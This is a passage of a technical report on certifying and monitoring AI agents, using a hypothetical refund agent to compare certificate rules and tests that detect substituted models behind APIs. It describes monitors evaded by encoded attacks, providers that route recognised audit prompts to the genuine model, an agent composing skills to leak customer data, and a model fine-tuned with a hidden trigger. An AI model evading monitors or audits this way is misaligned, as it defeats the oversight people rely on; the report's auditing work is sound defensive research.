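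Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench tasks. Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model. They also cite a public leaderboard on which one model's score differed by nearly 48 points between two harnesses.

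The choice of models explains most of this disagreement. Bulut used runs submitted over almost three years, including some from very weak models, so differences between models were bound to be the largest source of variance. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked three models with almost the same coding scores, which left little variance for the model to explain. The share of variance attributed to the model therefore depends on which systems a study compares.

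A small share can still correspond to a large effect. In the SWE-bench runs behind the 14% figure, the harness effect has a standard deviation of about 0.92 on the log-odds scale. If a model solves a task half the time in an average harness, it would solve it about 28% of the time in a harness one standard deviation worse. The shop has already chosen M1, so the payment company isn't choosing among models. It needs to know how much M1's behaviour changes between the assessor's set-up and the shop's.

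Asking M1 alone more questions would not answer that. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* how well agent benchmarks would reproduce their own rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and harness. It was between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models, because a different harness could reorder them. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. If the assessor has money for another 300 test conversations, it would be better spent on testing the assembled refund agent.

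### Adding up certificates for parts

Testing every assembled agent takes a lot of work, so it would be convenient to certify parts once and calculate the rest. Engineers do this for ordinary machines. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, examine when it works for agents. In their framework, each part has a contract that states what the part may assume at the start, which constraints it must satisfy and what it has authority to do. Two parts, A and B, can work in sequence if four conditions hold:

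1. B accepts the kind of output that A produces.
2. A's guarantees, together with any check at the handoff, establish everything that B assumes.
3. A's contract permits nothing that B's contract forbids.
4. If A recovers from an error, the result still meets B's assumptions.

These conditions are enough if every part always satisfies its contract. For parts that sometimes fail, the usual method is to multiply their success rates, which also assumes that the failures are independent.

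Suppose the refund agent has ten parts, each of which meets its contract in 98% of runs, and the handoffs between them never fail. If failures are independent, all ten parts succeed together with probability

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 81.7%.

Without that assumption, the general lower bound for m parts with success rates p₁, …, p_m is

P(all succeed) ≥ max(0, p₁ + … + p_m − (m − 1)).

For the refund agent this gives 9.8 − 9 = 0.8, or 80%. Each of the ten parts fails in 2% of runs. If no two parts ever fail in the same run, 20% of runs contain a failure, and if the parts always fail in the same runs, only 2% do. The share of runs with no failure can therefore be anywhere from 80% to 98%.

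The two calculations are close here because the parts are reliable, but the bound quickly becomes useless for less reliable ones. With ten parts at 90% each, it is zero. Imperfect handoffs also lower the bound. If each of the nine succeeds in 98% of runs, the bound for the whole agent falls from 80% to 62%.

Each part's 98% success rate must also hold inside the assembled agent, on the inputs the part gets there. The bound holds however the parts' failures are related, but only if the success rates are correct. If M1 met its contract in 98% of written tests but lost 15 percentage points on assembly, as Opus and DeepSeek did in map-reduce, the bound would be 65%. The bound therefore can't establish premise 4, because it assumes that each part behaves as well in the agent as it did in its own test.

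### When failures coincide

For parts that must all succeed, overlapping failures are good news, because fewer runs contain a failure. For a backup or a reviewer they are bad news. If two parts fail with probabilities q₁ and q₂, both fail with probability

q₁q₂ + Cov(F₁, F₂),

where F₁ and F₂ equal 1 when the corresponding part fails and 0 otherwise. A positive covariance makes the double failure more likely than the simple product suggests.

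Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this overlap in 18,000 runs of two agents working in sequence on retail and financial tasks, such as applying refund policies. Ordinary code scored the results. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the runs in which either failed. Giving the second agent a different model reduced the association between their failures, but choosing that model from a different vendor did not reduce it further.

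Suppose the shop adds a reviewer that also runs on M1, and that the agent and the reviewer each miss 2% of bad refunds. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.04% of bad refunds. With the measured overlap of 90%, both would miss about 1.9%, or 47 times as many, and the reviewer would be almost worthless. The agents in the experiment failed much more often than 2% of the time, so the overlap for a good refund agent could differ. But the shop would be unwise to assume independence, and a reviewer built on another model seems worth the small extra effort.

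Fitting a statistical model to the overlap is risky too. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct a three-part example in which a standard model matches every part's success rate and every pair's joint success rate. The model estimates a 39.2% chance that all three succeed, but the true value is 33.0%. More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. They prefer to calculate the lowest overall success rate consistent with the measured joint successes. For one four-part system, this gave a guaranteed minimum of 24.6% using data on single parts and pairs, and 41.2% once they added data on groups of three.

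When the whole agent is available, testing it end to end is simpler and usually takes far fewer runs than certifying each part separately. As with M1 alone, 300 randomly chosen conversations without a failure would support a success rate above 99% at 95% confidence. Getting the same 99% from ten separate certificates, without assuming that the parts fail independently, would require a failure rate below 0.1% for each part. Showing that for all ten parts with 95% overall confidence would take about 5,300 error-free runs per part, or 53,000 in total.

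Bhardwaj and colleagues limit any such certificate to the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of parts used in the tests. Ten certificates from ten test beds would rarely have the same scope.

### Certificates for replacing a part

Priami (2026), in *GenOS*, proves a related result about replacing one component of an AI coding workflow with another. It treats each layer, such as interpreting the prompt or generating the code, as a random process that passes its output to the next. Somebody must first declare an observer, which is a rule for deciding which outcomes count as the same. Each layer i then has a defect η_i, the most by which equivalent inputs can lead to different distributions of observed outcomes. If ε₀ is the initial difference between the two workflows, then for any event A that the observer can distinguish,

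|P(A in the old workflow) − P(A in the new workflow)| ≤ ε₀ + η₁ + … + η_n.

If there is no initial difference and each of five layers has a defect of at most 1 point, the rate of wrong payouts can change by at most 5 points. This bound is very close to what the payment company wants when it asks whether two agents match within a margin.

The defects are hard to measure. A defect is defined over every pair of equivalent inputs, but sampling covers only the pairs that somebody tries, which may not include the worst one. Sampling also takes many calls. By Priami's formula, estimating the difference for 50 pairs of inputs to within 1 point, with two possible outcomes and 95% confidence, requires about 180,000 independent calls for each input.

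Priami also proves that if a sound checker must approve every result before release, every released result meets its contract, however badly the generator behaves. If ordinary code enforces the $50 refund cap, M1 cannot exceed $50 in a single payment, even if its score on every benchmark falls to zero after assembly. Premise 4 is therefore easy to satisfy for properties that code can check exactly, provided no payment can bypass the checker.

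### Harms outside every contract

All these bounds cover only the events that somebody wrote down. Suppose the contracts require the order lookup to return the correct record to the shop's agent, the email tool to deliver each message unchanged to the address it is given, and M1 to approve only qualifying refunds. All three could keep their contracts in every run while the agent looked up one customer's home address and emailed it to another customer.

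To see why no calculation from the contracts can limit this, let L be a data leak and C the event that every part meets its contract. Then

P(L) = P(L and C) + P(L and not C).

In the ten-part example, the certificates limit the second term to at most 20%, because C fails in at most 20% of runs. They don't limit the first term, because a leak can occur even when C holds. If every success rate were 100%, the second term would be zero, but P(L) could still be anywhere between 0 and 1.

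The four conditions for joining parts would not catch the leak either, because no contract mentions sending addresses to strangers. They would expose a clash if one contract permitted it and another forbade it. In Priami's framework, an observer that records only payments would treat a leaky agent and a discreet one as equivalent. Priami's harmless example is a pair of sorting programs, one of which also alters the original list. An observer that looks only at the returned list cannot tell them apart.

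Skills that are individually attested and legitimate could together let an agent extract data in a way nobody approved. *Who Governs the Machine?* calls this the composition problem and proposes scoring the risk of each combination during a session, based on how sensitive the data is, whether the action can be undone, how unusual the request is and whether it fits the agent's task. The proposal has no tested weights or thresholds yet, and a score can only reflect the kinds of risk its designers thought of.

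Once somebody has thought of a harm, the shop can add a requirement for the whole agent, such as "no customer's details reach anyone else", and change the parts to support it. The email tool could accept an order number instead of an address and write only to the customer who placed that order. This would stop messages to strangers, but M1 could still put one customer's address in a message to another. The assessor could test for that by adding invented customer records to the order system and searching the agent's outgoing messages for details from them.

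## Whether a certificate survives changes to the agent

Suppose the shop starts again without the router and the email tool, and the assessor tests the whole refund agent: M1 with its safety filter, a fixed prompt, the order lookup, refunds of up to $50 and a memory that starts empty. The agent pays out wrongly in 0.8% of test conversations and receives a certificate. On the day it goes live, an attestation of all these parts matches the certificate exactly. Premise 5 requires that nothing relevant change after that. Something will change within days, so the payment company needs a rule for deciding when the agent still counts as the certified unit. The four main candidates give different results even for ordinary updates.

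### Where changes come from

The shop makes some changes deliberately, such as editing the prompt, and its suppliers make others. M1's developer can release a new version under the same name, and the courier can change its tracking service behind the same interface. Both can do so in good faith. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governable Individuals* that providers retire and replace models on their own schedules, so a model's name is weak evidence of which model is running. A changed digest will reveal a new version of M1 only if the shop runs the model on its own server.

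The agent also changes itself. Its memory grows with every conversation, and some agents write reusable procedures, called skills. Qin and colleagues give the example of ASPIRE, a robot agent from Nvidia that writes skills based on records of its own attempts and keeps those that pass testing. This raised its success rate on long, unfamiliar tasks from 4% to 31% with no human involved. People deploy such an agent because it will change, so forbidding change would defeat the purpose.

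### Any change voids the certificate

Let c₀ be the configuration that the assessor tested and c_t the configuration at time t. Under the strictest rule, the certificate holds only while

H(c_t) = H(c₀).

Common Criteria certificates do not carry over from version 1.0 of a product to version 1.0.1. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a similar rule for agents. Its Trust Certificate contains the test scenarios, the results, a verdict and a signature. The signature covers the agent's code, the model version and the version of the ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts and regulations that is used to generate the tests. A change to any of these invalidates the certificate, and it expires after a set time.

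The best argument for the strict rule is that people are bad at guessing which changes matter. Tuan and Sanyal tested an agent that screens new customers for money laundering at a Vietnamese bank, without giving it power to act. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a misconfigured setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. An engineer might well consider a change to such a setting on a certified agent cosmetic.

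The main objection is the time reassessment takes. If the shop changes something every five days and each reassessment takes three days, the agent will have a valid certificate only 40% of the time. The shop would also have a reason to put off security fixes. Memory makes the problem worse because it changes with every conversation. Tuan and Sanyal's signature avoids this by not covering memory, but as a result, like Zhou's tool digest, it can't detect a false claim that a customer plants in memory.

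### Changes inside a pre-approved envelope

An assessor could instead approve a set of configurations, E, in advance. The certificate then holds as long as c_t is in E.

Tuan and Sanyal's operational envelope looks like such a set, but it limits what an agent may do, not how its owner may alter it. They define it as

E_A = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
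| Π | Permitted actions | Look up orders; refund up to $50 |
| Σ | Domains in which the agent may reason | Returns and refunds |
| Φ | Safety properties that must always hold | Never refund the same order twice |
| Γ | Rules that constrain decisions | Consumer law |
| Λ | Level of autonomy, from L0 to L3 | L2: act alone within limits, escalate when unsure |

An agent complies if every step it takes satisfies all the relevant conditions. But its certificate still lapses when the code or model changes, even if the new version also complies. For the certificate to survive, the assessor would also have to list the permitted changes. For the refund agent, the assessor might let the shop reword greetings freely, and install a new version of M1 if the whole agent then passes 300 new test conversations. The agent's memory could hold facts about customers but not rules for deciding claims, and its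 tools would have to stay the same.

This arrangement lets an independent assessor decide which changes are acceptable before the shop has a commercial reason to rush one out. Routine maintenance can continue in the meantime.

The assessor has to vouch for agents that nobody has built yet. Three model versions, five prompts and four memory settings make 60 configurations, and testing each one with 300 conversations would take 18,000 test conversations. Testing each change separately would take fewer conversations but could miss interactions between changes, since Gringras found that an instruction that barely affects one model can do much more harm to another.

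Even a single configuration is hard to test thoroughly. Tuan and Sanyal require the scenarios in a certificate to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements. In their pilot, the best of four methods for generating scenarios covered 48% of a 125-item checklist on average, and no agent reached the 95% pass rate required for outright approval. The envelope is useful for recording what an assessor is certifying, but nobody has yet shown that it can keep a certificate valid from one version of an agent to the next.

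### A fixed boundary on effects

Qin and colleagues give up on finding identity in the agent's parts. They write about robots that keep learning, though most of the scheme would work for software agents too:

1. The operator writes a boundary contract. It states the agent's purpose, prohibitions, maximum authority, capabilities and memory format, as well as who may update it and how auditors can check it.
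2. A hash of this contract becomes the agent's public identity.
3. A gate outside the model intercepts each proposed action and works out its effect, meaning what it would read, write, change or spend.
4. If the effect is inside the boundary, the gate allows the action and logs it. The agent can learn, store memories and add skills on the same terms, and its identity stays the same.
5. Anything that would widen the boundary, such as a new kind of effect or a new model supplier, needs a transaction signed with the operator's key. This changes the contract and therefore the hash, on a public record.

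The agent counts as the same as long as H(B_t) = H(B₀), where B is the boundary contract. The strongest argument for this test is that the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it can survive any amount of learning. Qin and colleagues also tried teaching three small open models their limits, but this produced general caution instead of obedience to the particular rule. It worked little or no better than teaching a shuffled version of the rule with no usable content.

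The gate did better when Qin and colleagues ran 32 encoded attacks against four kinds of monitor in a software testbed. A monitor that judged actions by their names allowed 75% of the attacks, two that examined the text or file paths allowed 50% and 25%, and one that traced what each action actually touched allowed none. This is encouraging, but 32 attacks are few, and some had already beaten the simpler monitors before the tracer existed. The guarantee also depends on working out each action's effects correctly, which is impossible in general for arbitrary programs. Qin and colleagues therefore recommend restricting agents to a limited set of structured actions. A refund agent could easily work within this restriction.

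The more serious objection for the payment company is that the boundary preserves the agent's authority but not its competence. Wrong payouts, each under $50, could rise from 0.8% to 15% of conversations, and it would still count as the same agent. The gate could stop these payouts only if ordinary code could tell which orders qualify, and then the shop would have little need for M1 to decide.

The operator who signs changes here is the shop, so the payment company should treat a new hash as a new agent until the assessor has also approved it. Qin and colleagues worry that operators who receive too many requests will sign them without reading. They suggest a lighter signature for routine changes within pre-approved limits, which would bring back some of the assessor's earlier difficulties.

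### Authority that follows the evidence

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a graded one: how much should this agent be allowed to do, given what is known about it now? The answer depends on a distinction between valid evidence and applicable evidence. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, X_t),

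where X_t is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. If a fraud ring turns up after a test with honest customers, the test report is still genuine and unexpired, so it is valid, but it no longer applies. The system then works out which claims about the agent have lost their support. A policy translates the remaining claims into a level of authority, which can never exceed a ceiling that the agent's principal has set. The refund limit might fall from $50 to $10, or a person might have to approve each payment. New evidence can restore the old limit.

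Each change in authority also advances a counter, the authority epoch. If the system approves a refund in epoch 41 and the limit falls while the refund waits in a queue, the gateway rejects the refund in epoch 42 and can require a new decision.

Of the four rules, only this one responds when the world changes but the agent does not. It also wastes less, because a doubtful change can reduce the agent's authority without shutting it down. But it works only if somebody notices the change and has recorded which evidence depends on it. If a supplier silently replaces a model, X_t looks the same and the agent keeps its full authority. Shajari has tested a prototype only in trading, with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored authority as intended, ignored irrelevant changes and rejected out-of-date orders at a local gateway. These tests show that the software follows its policy,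 but somebody still has to judge how much evidence the policy should require for an action such as a $50 refund.

The payment company could run this system, since it carries out the refunds. If the shop ran it, the shop would decide which evidence still applied to its own agent.

### Four changes to the refund agent

Suppose the shop rewords the greeting in the prompt, installs a new version of M1 from the same developer and adds the email tool. After some persuasive conversations, the agent also changes itself by storing a rule that damage claims under $20 need no photo, although the returns policy requires one.

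For the envelope, the table uses the assessor's list of permitted changes. For continuous authorisation, it assumes a ceiling that excludes email and a policy that a person must approve every refund if the test no longer applies.

| Change | Any change voids | Pre-approved envelope | Fixed boundary on effects | Continuous authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New greeting | Void | Certificate survives | Same agent | Authority unchanged |
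| New version of M1 | Void | Survives if the agent passes the new test | Same agent | A person approves refunds until a new test |
| Email tool | Void | Void | Blocked until the shop signs; then a new identity | Email blocked |
| Learned rule about photos | Void | Void | Same agent | A person approves refunds, if the system notices the rule |

The strict rule gives the wrong answer for the greeting, at least if the greeting has no effect on payouts. The boundary rule gives the wrong answer for the photo rule, because the gate can't distinguish a $15 refund with a photo from one without. The envelope seems to do best, but only because this assessor happened to think of learned rules. Somebody also has to find the new rule among thousands of stored sentences, and software can't always tell whether a sentence like "Ms Ortiz never needs to send photos" is a rule or a fact.

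The best rule depends on what the certificate covers. If it covers only a $50 limit on any single refund, a fixed boundary is enough, and the shop can replace M1 every week. If it covers the rate of wrong payouts, M1 needs new tests after any change that could affect its decisions, so an envelope with built-in retesting is more suitable. Continuous authorisation can be added to either rule and is probably worthwhile where fraud patterns change quickly.

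### Substantial modification in EU law

The European Union's AI Act has its own rule for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A retailer's refund agent would probably not be high-risk, but the rule is still a useful comparison because lawmakers had to choose a threshold. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, sets out the definition in Article 3(23). A change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if

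- the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it, and
- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or modifies the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

Under Article 43(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantially modified system must undergo a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment do not count as substantial. The law is therefore closest to the pre-approved envelope, but it is more lenient in that an unplanned change to a system needs no new assessment if it does not affect the system's compliance or purpose.

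If the refund agent were high-risk, the new greeting would almost certainly pass. The other changes are harder to classify. CERRE considers a hiring tool whose vendor replaces the underlying model, significantly affecting accuracy, and concludes that the classification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update. It also lists added tools and revised prompts that unlock new capabilities as changes that can alter a system's risks. The learned rule about photos would be exempt only if the provider had planned for that kind of learning and assessed it. A provider can make later changes easier by describing the system broadly at the start, so the range of changes allowed is partly a business decision.

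The wording is also open to some dispute. Article 3(23) concerns changes that affect compliance, while the explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to changes that "may affect" it and gives a new operating system as an example. Under the second wording, an unplanned new version of M1 would surely qualify even before anyone had tested it. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

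A new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected, according to the Commission's general guide to product rules, which CERRE cites. That would reduce the work required even under the strict rule. But for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including employment and education, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body, so a payment company that wanted an independent opinion would still have to ask for one.

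*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements but left Articles 3(23) and 43(4) unchanged. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if their designs change significantly afterwards. A provider could therefore avoid the new requirements by keeping an old design unchanged, even if a newer one would be safer.

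### Many small changes

Rules that judge one change at a time have a gap. Suppose the assessor's envelope permits any update that raises the rate of wrong payouts by at most 0.3 percentage points over the previous version. If p₀ is the certified rate, then after n updates

p_n ≤ p₀ + 0.3n points.

Ten permitted updates could take the refund agent from 0.8% to 3.8%. By then the shop might have replaced the model, rewritten every sentence of the prompt and filled the memory, leaving hardly anything the assessor tested.

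The strict rule stops this series at the first step. Continuous authorisation may not stop it at all if the system classes each change as too minor to affect whether the old test still applies. The boundary rule accepts the whole series on principle. Qin and colleagues compare their agent to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace every plank in turn, and say the agent remains the same individual because of its commitment. That is a reasonable answer about who is responsible for the agent, but the payment company can't use it to work out how often the agent makes mistakes.

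A simple remedy is to compare each version with the certified one and not with its predecessor:

p_n ≤ p₀ + ε.

This also makes the change much easier to detect. In 300 test conversations, a rise from 0.8% to 1.1% means about three wrong payouts instead of two or three, which nobody would notice. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 16,000 conversations with each version. A rise from 0.8% to 3.8% means about eleven wrong payouts in 300 conversations, which an assessor would almost certainly notice.

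CERRE suggests that regulators consider a similar backstop, periodically checking whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification. It warns that this would increase the compliance burden, but one test of 300 conversations every few months seems a modest burden for an agent that handles money.

The check has to include the systems around the agent. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm after it. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, and its accuracy improves. The alarm system has not changed, but it now receives scores on a different scale from the one its developers tested, and may miss a patient who is getting worse.

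## Detecting a substituted model from its answers

Every rule for keeping a certificate current has trouble when a supplier replaces a model without telling anyone. If the shop calls M1 over the internet, the shop and any auditor it hires get back only text, and the auditor has to work out from it whether M1 wrote it. Statistical tests can do this fairly well for models with public weights, at a cost of cents per audit, but they can miss a substitute that is closely related to the advertised model.

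Some services appear to swap models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 papers, and checked 24 endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Anonymous individuals run most of the 17 services, so the shop's supplier is probably more reliable. The results don't show that anyone intended to deceive.

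### Full and partial substitution

Let P be the distribution of answers that the advertised model gives to a prompt, and R the distribution for a cheaper substitute. If a service sends a fraction ρ of its requests to the substitute, its customers receive answers from

Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR.

An honest service has ρ = 0, and one that substitutes every answer has ρ = 1. Values in between are harder to detect because some of the answers are genuine. The substitute could be another company's model, a smaller model from the same family, an earlier release or a compressed copy of the advertised model.

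The provider may also know that auditors are testing it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets ρ depend on the prompt. A provider that recognises a test question can send it to the genuine model and keep using the substitute for other questions, so auditors need questions that look like ordinary traffic.

The text of the refund agent's answers contains much more evidence of substitution than its error rate does, because the auditor can use every word rather than one verdict per conversation. If M1 pays out wrongly in 0.8% of conversations, the substitute does so in 5%, and the substitute gets a tenth of the requests, the overall error rate rises only to about 1.2%. Detecting a rise that small again takes thousands of conversations.

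### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the service with a trusted copy of the model. The auditor sends both the same prompts several times, with the same settings, and computes

D = (average similarity within the service's answers) + (average similarity within the copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

The test compares a service's answers with those from a reference copy of the model, measuring the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by how many positions have the same character or token. If the service runs the same model as the copy, answers from the two sources should be about as similar to each other as answers from the same source are. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of flagging a service that really does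 deviate) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11.

Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the model, scores all 101 by how highly the local model ranks each of their words, and finds the percentile of the service's answer among the local ones. If the two models are the same, the percentiles from many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, which a standard test can check. The auditor can use ordinary prompts and ask each one once, so the provider has little by which to recognise an audit. The test usually had more power than Gao and colleagues' in these experiments, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions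 of Gemma and Mistral.

Both tests assume that the auditor knows the service's settings, and small differences in those settings can change the result. One provider of Mistral left out the space at the start of each answer. Gao and colleagues' test flagged this provider in every trial, but in only 21% of trials after Zhu and colleagues put the space back.

### One model, many output distributions

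Honest providers serve the same model in different ways. They choose a temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. Some apply penalties that discourage repetition, and some add a default system prompt. They rarely document these choices. "M1" therefore refers to a family of distributions, P_c, with one member for each legitimate configuration c in a set C. The hypothesis that the provider is honest becomes

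H₀: the answers come from P_c, for some c in C.

Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis. If a test compares the service with only one member of the family, collecting more data makes a false accusation more likely. A provider with a slightly different temperature produces a different distribution, and the test will detect that difference once the sample is large enough.

Such differences are common. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared providers of the same open-weight model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that their test can reject a service because its configuration changed, even if its model didn't. They acknowledge that the test alone can't distinguish a substituted model from a hidden wrapper or an added tool.

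Gao and colleagues used a small composite null for their commercial audits, flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and 16-bit versions of the model. This controls false alarms but can reduce power, and the loss may be much greater when C has many members. If C is too broad, a substitute can pass as an unusual configuration of the real model.

What belongs in C is partly a policy decision. Someone who wants a cheap chatbot may not mind compressed weights, but if the assessor certified one particular weight file, a compressed copy is a different item.

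### How API-TAIL works

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a paper from the company TokenRhythm, found a way to accept a broad family and still detect many substitutes. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all its answers together, whereas partial substitution adds some odd answers to an otherwise normal batch. API-TAIL corrects for the common shift and counts the odd answers that remain:

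1. The auditor sends N prompts to the service and collects one answer to each.
2. A local copy of the claimed model reads each answer and calculates how surprising each token (a word or part of a word) is in its context. The surprise is s_t(T) = −log q_{t,T}(y_t), where q_{t,T}(y_t) is the probability that the model gives to token y_t at temperature T. The whole answer gets the score

   z(T) = Σ(s_t(T) − H_t(T)) / √(Σσ_t²(T)),

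   where H_t(T) and σ_t²(T) are the mean and variance of the surprise that the model's own choice of token would have at that point.
3. The auditor tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one, T̂, at which the scores of the whole batch add up to as near zero as possible.
4. The auditor counts the answers that still have a score above 3: K = #{r : z_r(T̂) > 3}.
5. The auditor also generates answers locally under every configuration in C and simulates honest audits with them. For each configuration, this gives the 95th percentile of K. The threshold τ is the largest of these percentiles, and the auditor flags the service if K > τ.

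Subtracting the expected surprise makes different kinds of answer comparable, since a poem contains more unexpected words than a returns policy. If an answer's expected total surprise, computed from the local copy, is 60 with a standard deviation of 8, and the actual total is 92, then z = (92 − 60) / 8 = 4.

If the scores of genuine answers followed a normal distribution exactly, only about 0.3 answers in 200 would score above 3. The actual thresholds were between 5 and 8 such answers, because real scores don't fit the distribution exactly and C includes settings that no change of temperature can reproduce. With a threshold of 7, the auditor needs at least eight answers scoring above 3 to flag a service. A substitute that handles 10% of the requests writes about 20 of the 200 answers, so around 40% of its answers must score above 3 if almost none of the genuine ones do.

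Fitting the temperature is essential. When Mei and colleagues fixed it at 1 instead, the test's power to detect the main substitute fell to zero in three of four set-ups (two claimed models, each with short and long answers).

The audit's result also depends on what C includes. In each set-up, C had 16 to 19 members, covering various temperatures, penalties, a default system prompt and some compressed weights. Without the penalties, the auditor would have flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 26.9% of short-answer audits. Mei and colleagues included penalties because they had found in an earlier study that this service uses one. An auditor who knew less about a model's providers could easily leave out a setting that an honest provider uses.

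### Results on real services

Mei and colleagues audited services that offer Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, two models with public weights. They collected short answers of at most 30 tokens at a fixed temperature and long answers of up to 400 tokens at each provider's default settings. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

Of the 26 endpoints classed as plain and honest, none had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%, and 23 had rates below 1% for both short and long answers. But a shop that ran monthly audits on the endpoint with the highest rate would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the results were independent.

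"Honest" here means that the provider's public information and a short check of its settings gave no reason to exclude it. Nobody had proof of which weights these endpoints were running. If a provider had secretly substituted a few answers and passed, that pass would have counted as a success for the test.

Mei and colleagues measured statistical power by mixing real answers from substitute models with answers they generated locally with the claimed model. The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect 10% substitution.

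| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
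| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test's power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. All three exceptions involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. With long answers from the developer's platform, power was only 7% even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. The same release was much easier to detect from another provider, so the platform's default settings may make its answers hard to distinguish from the claimed model's. This is worrying for the shop because a close relative of M1 on the developer's own platform is one of the more likely substitutes.

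The audit's power to detect substitution also depends on the share of requests the substitute handles. For Qwen3.6-27B from the other provider, with long answers, a 200-request audit has 69% power when the substitute handles 10% of requests, but 19% when it handles 5%. Doubling the audit to 400 requests raises power to 93% at the 10% share, but only to 30% at the 5% share.

Mei and colleagues left ten unusual endpoints out of the 26. One of these adds its own system prompt, and they flagged it in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones. The local copy doesn't receive that prompt, so answers that make sense with it look strange without it. Endpoints with 4-bit weights passed almost every short-answer audit, but long-answer audits flagged the five Gemma ones at rates from 2% to 53%. Some of these endpoints also ignored the requested temperature or added a prompt, so compression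 may not be the cause of the flags.

Mei and colleagues gave the two older tests the same set of legitimate configurations and the same rule for choosing a threshold. With 200 requests and short answers, both tests had zero power to detect the main substitutes when these supplied 10% of the answers. The tests flagged almost nothing, so they also raised almost no false alarms. They probably missed the substitutions because their thresholds had to allow for the largest shift that any honest configuration causes, and replacing a tenth of the answers shifts the whole sample by less than that.

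This comparison somewhat understates what the older tests can do. The matched version of Gao and colleagues' test used two answers per prompt, while the original used about ten. When Mei and colleagues tried ten answers per prompt for Qwen, power was still zero, even at 25% substitution. But neither test was designed for unknown settings. If the shop's contract fixed the temperature, penalties and system prompt, the auditor could compare M1's service with a single reference, and the older tests might work well again.

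### What a pass supports

If M1's weights are public and its service passes the test, the auditor can say that the text was consistent with M1 under some legitimate configuration. How much this should reassure the payment company depends on which substitution it suspects. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the service sends a tenth of its requests to an earlier release. If the test would detect this 69% of the time and almost never raises a false alarm, a pass lowers the probability to about 7%. If the test cannot detect that substitution, the probability stays at 20%.

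None of the substitutes in the experiments was a fine-tuned (further trained) copy of the claimed model. This gap matters because somebody could train M1 to be generous to customers who mention a lawyer, and its other answers might hardly change. Gao and colleagues could often detect fine-tuning that consisted of one pass through 1,000 examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. But they knew the model's settings, and nobody has shown that API-TAIL would do as well.

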